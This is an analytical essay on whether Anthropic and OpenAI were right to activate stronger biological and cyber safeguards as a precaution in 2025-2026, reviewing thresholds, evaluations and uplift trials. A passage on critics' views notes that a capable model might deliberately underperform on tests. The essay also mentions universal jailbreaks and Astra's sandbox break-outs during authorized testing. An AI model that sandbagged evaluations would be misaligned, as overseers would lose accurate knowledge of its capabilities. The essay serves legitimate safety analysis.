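# Is activating stronger AI safeguards as a precaution, without a clear threshold determination, sound practice?

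## What did Anthropic and OpenAI do in 2025, and on what rule?

Precautionary activation means applying the safeguards for a danger threshold without having determined that an AI model crossed it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did it in July with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, and again in August with GPT-5. In each case, the danger was that the model could help with biological weapons, and the company wrote that it had not established that this ability reached the threshold defined in its own policy.

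Each company acted under a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December. Both are voluntary. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published when Opus 4 appeared, notes that a company can change such a policy at will, judges its own compliance, and risks little beyond its reputation if it breaks the policy.

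### Thresholds, safeguards and two kinds of test

A safety framework requires a company to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. Some safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, limit what users can get out of it. Others protect the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

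In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the relevant threshold is CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model at CBRN-3 needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment and security protections aimed at attackers below the level of a state. Models well below the threshold need only the baseline, ASL-2. The corresponding threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is High capability, which in biology means that the model could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021.

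Companies can't directly test whether a model meets such a definition, because that would mean letting a novice try to build a weapon. They rely instead on two kinds of indirect test. A rule-out evaluation is a test that any model above the threshold should pass, such as a set of hard questions about laboratory work. If that assumption holds, a model that fails is below the threshold. A model that passes may be above or below it, because a model can answer laboratory questions very well and still be of little use to a beginner at the bench. Showing that a model is above the threshold takes a rule-in evaluation, which is harder and slower. This is often a trial in which people attempt a related but harmless task with and without the model, so that researchers can measure uplift, the improvement the model brings over other available tools.

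A model can thus score too high on every rule-out evaluation to be shown safe before anyone has run a conclusive rule-in evaluation to show whether it is dangerous. What happens to the model then depends on how the company wrote its rule.

### From "not crossed" to "cannot rule out"

For some time this gap made no practical difference. Anthropic released every Claude model before Opus 4 under ASL-2. In April 2025 OpenAI still wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. That judgment included o1, its 2024 reasoning model.

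The last findings that models were below the threshold already came with warnings. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, "sufficiently far below" CBRN-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it also noted that the model had improved somewhat on stand-in tasks for biological weapons work and that its successors might soon be near or over the threshold. In its June 18 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI still put o3, released in April, below High but said it expected coming models to reach that level. It conceded that its assessments depended on assumptions that are hard to test, and it rejected waiting to see whether a biological attack took place before deciding how much protection was enough.

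By the date of that post Anthropic had already released a model about which it could make no such finding.

### Anthropic's reasoning on Claude Opus 4

After launching Sonnet 3.7, and before it had results for Opus 4, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they might become necessary. It also expected the first version to need a good deal of correction and wanted to start that work early.

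Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some of the outside experts whom Anthropic had asked to test it reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company was not claiming that the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had also improved, but Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold.

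Anthropic's rule was in RSP version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release. A model could stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic showed that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had to map the likely threats, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, including in versions stripped of their safety training, and forecast whether later improvements would change that conclusion. The model also had to be unlikely to reach the threshold even after tuning that a moderately resourced group could carry out, so a model below CBRN-3 could still fail the standard. The policy committed Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it was "unable to make the required showing".

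Treating Opus 4 as though it had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold required Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. The next weapons threshold concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Although Anthropic was uncertain about CBRN-3, it was confident about this higher threshold and found that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that the model was below CBRN-3.

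Anthropic's announcement supports both the view that it was required to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 and the view that it chose to. Anthropic said that it must apply stronger protections to models that reach a threshold and to models that it has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. Opus 4 was in the second group, so on this reading ASL-3 was compulsory. But Anthropic also said that it "proactively decided" on ASL-3, and that the RSP allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

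Part of the trouble is an ambiguity in the word "required". When Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, it meant that it did not know whether the model's abilities were dangerous enough to call for such protections. The obligation in the RSP depends on something else, namely on whether Anthropic has managed to show that the model is well below the line. The company could be quite ignorant on the first point and still be bound on the second. (A footnote in the RSP muddies this again: it speaks of a possibly long period in which Anthropic cannot rule out the risk and so will "choose to implement" the safeguards.)

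In early 2025, Anthropic voluntarily began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for a model it had not yet tested. By late May it had test results but had not shown that the model could do without ASL-3, so releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have broken its own policy. It could have postponed the launch and kept testing to try to rule out the need for ASL-3, but it chose to launch with the stronger protections and test afterwards. Given that Anthropic wanted to release the model, its policy required ASL-3, so the release did not go beyond the policy. Without the early preparation, Anthropic would have had to rely on interim measures or hold the model back.

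The most important protections Anthropic activated were its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block those in a forbidden category, at first only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get past all of a system's defences, because it believed an attacker would need long and repeated help and would gain little from a single fact. It also added slower monitoring after the event, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted scientific users. It counted more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy so large a file and would be easier to catch.

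### OpenAI's reasoning on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no default comparable to Anthropic's for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that deeper research is needed. The closest provision to Anthropic's default is a commitment to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination, but it doesn't specify what to do at launch.

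The three outcomes are examples, however, and the group was free to recommend something else, as it did in July 2025. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product on July 17, OpenAI said that it would treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In this respect OpenAI's decision was more of a free choice than Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, because its framework did not make the outcome predictable, as Anthropic's policy and test results did.

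OpenAI gave a reason that does not appear in Anthropic's account. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a modest improvement on them. The company argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good argument against comparing a model only with its predecessor, because a long series of small improvements would never trigger stronger safeguards. It supports activating safeguards at some point in the series before the crossing is certain. It does not show that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed the threshold, and choosing that model was a matter of judgment.

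OpenAI's staff put the case more forcefully in public. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that the risk was "very real" and releasing the model without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had activated the safeguards even though it lacked definitive evidence. Both statements appear in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid …* (Nolan, 2025). Nolan blurred the distinction between a precaution and a finding by explaining the High label as meaning that the model can give novices meaningful assistance, which OpenAI said it had not established.

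For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. It also ran two automated checks on all traffic. A fast classifier flagged biology-related content, and a slower reasoning model controlled whether the user saw the answer. Human reviewers could ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

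Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, a family of models behind a single product. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the High designation only to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, and repeated the wording from July almost unchanged. According to the card, SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar in ability to o3, which OpenAI had put below High as recently as June. OpenAI had other evidence too, but if SecureBio was right, the new designation at least partly reflected a change in how OpenAI handled doubt, not only a change in its models' abilities.

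### The same reasoning in cybersecurity, and a plain finding

OpenAI also followed a similar sequence in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below the High threshold and predicted that models would soon cross it. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

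OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) clearly describes a rule-out evaluation. The company studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It matched a benchmark to each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each benchmark. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, in part because the simulated networks lacked active defenders. Earlier models had each missed at least one threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had narrowly fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on that benchmark against the new model's 90%.

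Here too, the public statement was plainer than the document. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). In March, OpenAI extended the protections to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and continued testing. This time, the company announced on September 1, in *Path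 to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the release two days later, repeats the finding without the earlier reservation.

A different type of evidence made the difference in those few weeks. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from its training data, so it built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. While working on that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had discovered itself. It still takes some judgment to get from these targets to the "many" systems in the definition. But the testers had watched the model do the kind of thing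 the threshold describes, on their own machines and without hurting anyone. Testers can't do that for a biological threshold, and in February 2026 OpenAI was still only "treating" its models as High in biology.

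## Had the models crossed the biological threshold, and could the tests tell?

Anthropic's closest measure of how much Claude Opus 4 could really help with a biological weapon was a trial of written planning, described in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring such a weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

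The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each group's score by the control score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53. Every participant had critical failures.

### Working the numbers

Anthropic's threat analysis put the acceptable limit at an uplift of 2.8 times and the start of significant added risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic said its result was too close to rule out the threshold. The scores support that caution. The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 times would have required a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of exactly 2.8 times. In groups of eight to ten people, a difference of 2.5 points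 can easily come from who happened to take part.

The upper threshold is harder to interpret. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out this problem and noted that Anthropic had not published the scale's range. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, the Opus 4 group would have needed to score 105%. If it means a score of 80%, the ratio would be 3.2, well below 5.

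Anthropic also did not explain what the ± figures mean, so outsiders cannot calculate a proper margin of error for the ratio. As a crude illustration, the ends of the two ranges give a lowest ratio of 50 to 38, or about 1.3, and a highest of 76 to 12, or about 6.3. That range includes both of Anthropic's lines, 2.8 and 5. It is probably too wide if the ± describes the spread among participants, because an average varies less than individuals do. With nine people in each group, the ratio would then run from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, which still includes 2.8 but not 5. Either way, the trial was too small to show that Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit.

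### The other tests on Opus 4

Anthropic's other biological tests did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. Two long virology tasks required a model to design a complete, multi-step laboratory process. Anthropic took a score below 50% to mean that the model had not crossed the threshold, a score above 80% to mean that it had, and anything in between as a reason to test further. It also compared the models with experts on 33 questions about biological weapons and on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions.

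| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Out below 0.50; in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Out below 0.50; in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge | Level with experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

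On a strict reading, the 0.83 was a rule-in result, and Anthropic could have declared the threshold crossed, but it wrote only that the virology scores increased its concern. It also used its discretion with Sonnet 4, ruling the threshold out even though both of that model's virology scores fell in the zone that called for more testing. It relied partly on Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who had spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models and found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. It also cited Sonnet 4's smaller uplift in the planning trial, although it had run that trial on an earlier and probably less capable version of the model.

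The remaining tests added little. Anthropic distrusted the human grading of the knowledge questions, and Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Deloitte's staff reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Someone else could have reached a different conclusion about either model from the same results.

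### ChatGPT agent compared with o3

OpenAI listed no uplift trial among its biological tests of ChatGPT agent. It relied on question sets and on the opinions of experts who used the model. On most of the question sets, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High capability level.

On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI also tested tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work or from colleagues. Every model beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

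SecureBio's testers found the clearest difference. They judged ChatGPT agent to be roughly at o3's level except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and the comparison favoured ChatGPT agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. But the testers also judged that ChatGPT agent's skill at finding and combining sources gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

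OpenAI therefore had some evidence of a new ability, but little evidence of greater biological knowledge. It did not specify what score on these tests would mark the High threshold. If the results could not rule out High for ChatGPT agent in July, similar results could hardly have ruled it out for o3 in April. This casts more doubt on the April decision than on the July precaution.

The expert opinions also fit poorly with OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and for researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

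### The case that the tests miss the hard part

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, published a review of eight AI companies' biological testing three weeks after the release of Opus 4. They concluded that the testing did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

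The two conclusions are compatible because the tests were too weak to either establish or exclude the danger. A high score on a rule-out evaluation leaves the question open, and by mid-2025 models had high scores on most of the published question sets. Ho and Berg found that the companies described their other tests in too little detail to interpret. Anthropic had reported the most, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. Four of the eight companies had reported none.

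One of the two main objections to such tests from sceptics of the biological risk is that making a weapon takes manual skill, which people learn in the lab and which no written exam or planning exercise measures. Ho and Berg accepted that only physical trials could fully answer this objection, but thought that sceptics somewhat overstate it. Expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is also not manual, so high scores on tests of the other kinds should still be some evidence of risk. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some suspected that people overrate it as a barrier.

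The other objection is that a suitable laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed, which the companies' tests barely address. People worried about the risk reply that many people already have access to one. An incident from September 2026 gives this reply some weight. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support" weapons development. This suggests that a model's users include trained people doing worrying work, but not that the model gave them anything they lacked. These scientists are also a different group from the novices in the 2025 thresholds.

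### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested the objection about manual skill. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models, including Opus 4 and o3, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model.

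Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

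Other measures were more favourable to the models. People who had a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69% of people with a model succeeded, against 55% of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, although Anthropic compared scores for written plans, not the chance of completing a laboratory task.

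The trial only partly supports the sceptics' view of manual skill. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the unaided novices managed it. Far fewer managed to assemble pieces of DNA, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task. These are mistakes in analysis, and better models may stop making them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

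This is the best available evidence on whether Opus 4 and o3 had crossed a threshold defined by help to novices. It suggests a modest benefit, probably less than most people would call significant help with a weapon, but neither company had defined "significant" numerically. The trial may overstate the danger because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. It may also understate the danger because a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks and become better at using the models. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst case. They published it in February 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, so it could not have informed the release.

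Models appear to help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes a study of eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed. A company that tests only computer tasks is therefore likely to measure more uplift than a novice would get in a laboratory. The size of the gap for 2026 models is unknown because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025.

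### CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

Anthropic now uses a threshold called CB-1, defined much like the old CBRN-3, for help with known chemical and biological weapons. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it still had not firmly determined whether the model passed CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 says that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as passing and said this would be its default without compelling evidence to the contrary. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 the same way.

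The automated tests had become even less useful for this purpose. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on the two virology tasks. The 0.77 is lower than the 0.83 Anthropic reported for Opus 4 a year earlier, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Mythos 5 showed a similar drop from Anthropic's other recent models, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped steps the rubric gives marks for, rather than to lower capability. Anthropic had also stopped describing a score above 0.80 as ruling the threshold in, and now called it only "notable".

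The harder question in 2026 was whether models had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that a model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and every team had Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Independent graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5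 working days without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams and all of them used the model, so we can't tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Mythos 5 also did well at predicting and designing RNA sequences. In prediction, it scored above the 90th percentile of 57 top people in the field, who each had two to three hours. Most of its scores rose when Anthropic gave it more time and the reports of earlier attempts, so the standard test may understate what it can do.

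On the other side, experts found Mythos 5 weak at producing new ideas and poor at strategic judgment. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. These findings are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading scientist, but they rest on the opinions of small panels. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory.

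Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. As a precaution, it added new classifiers to Fable 5, the version of the same model for general use, to restrict advanced biological research. The post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this decision in proposing further levels between the existing ones.

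Anthropic's language on CB-1 was firmer by September. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities, whereas in June it had only treated Mythos 5 as having them. It again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. Comparing its CB-2 findings over time takes some care, because its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons since the previous such report.

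Anthropic kept the two versions separate in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

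## Should a company have to show that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous?

Under a precautionary rule, a company must apply safeguards unless it shows that the model is not dangerous, while under a proof-of-danger rule, it must apply them only once someone shows that the model is dangerous. The two rules give different answers only when tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, as with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 policy was precautionary, while OpenAI's framework left unclear cases to its leadership.

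### The case for each rule

The argument for precaution has three premises. The first is that protecting a harmless model is easier to reverse than leaving a dangerous one unprotected. The company can drop unneeded safeguards later, though users lose some legitimate help in the meantime, but nobody can undo the harm if someone uses an unprotected model to start an epidemic. The second is that conclusive tests arrive too late, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did to inform the release of Opus 4. The third is that the company is better placed to show safety than outsiders are to show danger, because it has the unprotected version of the model, the test results and the revenue. If all three are right, doubt should count in favour of safeguards. It doesn't follow that any doubt is enough, or that every safeguard does more good than harm.

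Defenders of a proof-of-danger rule can argue that safeguards are certain to block some legitimate work, while the harm is conjectural. They can add that the evidence of danger is weak, because the tests that did not show Opus 4 was safe also did not show that it could help a beginner do laboratory work. They can also object that nobody can prove a negative, so a precautionary rule will eventually apply to every model, and the public will learn nothing from a label that every model carries. Finally, a company that acts alone may take on the burden of safeguards while attackers use another company's model.

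Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider whether other public models are as capable and less protected, because its own release would then add little risk. But each company can reason this way about the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

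No set of tests can rule out every way a model might help an attacker, so the objection about proving a negative would be decisive if precaution required certainty. Anthropic's policy required only that a model be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 met this standard and Opus 4 did not. Engineers work to a comparable standard when they show that a bridge will carry well over its expected load, without showing that it can never fall.

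The reply is good but incomplete. Anthropic put no number on "sufficiently", and the standard distinguishes between models only while some still do badly on the tests. By 2026 Anthropic was treating its top models as past the threshold for known weapons by default. The objection fails in principle, but it holds in practice if Anthropic can't show that any leading model falls short, because the rule then applies to all of them.

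### An example with invented figures

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, releasing it without safeguards adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a harm worth a trillion dollars. The safeguards remove half of that added risk. Their expected benefit is then

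0.10 × 0.0001 × $1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 = $5 million a year.

Precaution is worthwhile if the company's expenses and the losses to legitimate users total less than that amount. The formula multiplies its factors, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold.

| Change to the example | Precaution pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| No change | $5 million a year |
| A crossing adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the harm | $50 million a year |
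| A crossing adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance | $500,000 a year |
| The chance that the model has crossed is 1% | $500,000 a year |
| The safeguards remove 5% of the added risk | $500,000 a year |

Suppose the safeguards cost $4 million a year. Someone who accepts the original figures should want them, and someone who thinks the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 should not. Both are reasoning correctly from their estimates, and no existing data would settle which estimate is right. A company can therefore act rationally without a threshold determination, and its critics can reasonably dispute the estimate it used.

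In the example, the burden of proof also depends on what the safeguards cost. If the model had certainly crossed the threshold, they would be worth $50 million a year. If they cost $5 million a year, the company should act once it thinks a crossing is at least 10% likely. Waiting until it is 90% sure would make sense only if they cost $45 million. Demanding proof of danger is therefore hard to defend unless safeguards are very expensive relative to the harm they prevent. A company that counts only its own losses will also tend to act too late, since most of a trillion-dollar harm would fall on other people.

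A company that activates safeguards as a precaution still has reason to keep testing. If safeguards cost $4 million, activating them on the 10% estimate has an expected net gain of $1 million a year. A perfect test would let the company pay for safeguards only if the model had crossed the threshold, which would raise the expected gain to $4.6 million. The test would therefore be worth up to $3.6 million a year, which is an argument for making a precautionary activation provisional, as Anthropic did.

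The added yearly chance of the harm is the hardest figure to supply in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither. The Forum concluded that capability thresholds are a workable compromise but left open how a company should determine that a model has crossed one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's estimates of harm from CBRN weapons as highly uncertain, though still useful for ranking scenarios.

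### Why thresholds defined by an end result favour "not crossed"

The biological thresholds describe a completed outcome in which a person makes or obtains a weapon with the model's help and uses it. Evaluators need evidence about the whole process to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but they can deny that it has by pointing to a single step where the model falls short. Since no test can cover the whole process, evaluators can always describe strong results on some steps as suggestive but insufficient.

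Suppose that a weapon takes five steps to make, and evaluators are 80% confident that the model gives enough help with each. If the five judgments are independent, their confidence that it gives enough help with all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Evaluators who think the model probably crosses the threshold on every step would then have to conclude that it probably doesn't cross it overall. The judgments are probably not independent, because a model that is good at one step tends to be good at the others, so the true figure would lie between 33% and 80%.

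This reasoning is sometimes sound. If attackers cannot get past a step even with the model's help, the model does not give them a weapon, however well it performs on the other steps. The reasoning becomes biased when evaluators count a step they are unsure about as one the model has failed. This bias does the most damage under a rule that requires proof of danger. A precautionary rule requires the company to show that attackers cannot complete a step with the model's help and still could not after later improvements, which is much harder than naming a doubtful step. A company may act below a threshold, as Anthropic did with its extra classifiers for Fable 5, but it does so at its own discretion, not because a trigger fixed in advance requires it.

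Some critics propose that companies keep the present thresholds as red lines and add lower warning levels tied to measurable results, such as how much time a team saves with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. Each level would cover one bottleneck in the process, and the company would commit beforehand to the result that triggers stronger safeguards. Once a model reached that result, the company would have to justify not strengthening its safeguards. A level could use a figure like the estimate of working time saved in the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.

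The proposal would make decisions more predictable, but someone still has to choose the numbers, and a poorly chosen number can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Saving weeks on one step does little for an attacker who can't complete another. A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger, as Mythos 5's virology scores apparently did.

### Do the frameworks trust their tests too much?

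Warning levels would still depend on tests, which some critics think companies already trust too much. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025. The three wrote under their own names in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about superintelligent AI.

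Their main technical point is that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may later get more out of it with better prompts, added tools or further training, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on the test. Companies that read a low score as an upper limit will miss dangerous models. Collman and his co-authors found that none of the five frameworks provided for estimating how often this would happen, or for stating how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They also found that OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to investigate and overrule an alarming result, but offered no way to detect a reassuring result that was wrong.

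The criticism applies most directly to findings that a model is below a threshold, such as OpenAI's judgment of o3. Precautionary activation partly answers it, because requiring a margin below the threshold allows for some error in a company's tests. Collman and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for requiring an affirmative case that the threshold was far enough away. But a margin without a number is hard to check. Collman and colleagues asked whether Google had a particular confidence level in mind or meant literally zero chance when it wrote "we cannot rule out". The same question applies to Opus 4, and the difference between a 10% chance and a 0.1% chance would decide whether most safeguards were worth having.

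Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities even when they are guesses, and they cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. The Frontier Model Forum's doubts about such estimates are well founded, but they don't justify keeping the estimates private. If companies published a guess at each factor, critics could at least see which one they disagree with. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company earned less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

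### How Google DeepMind handles doubt

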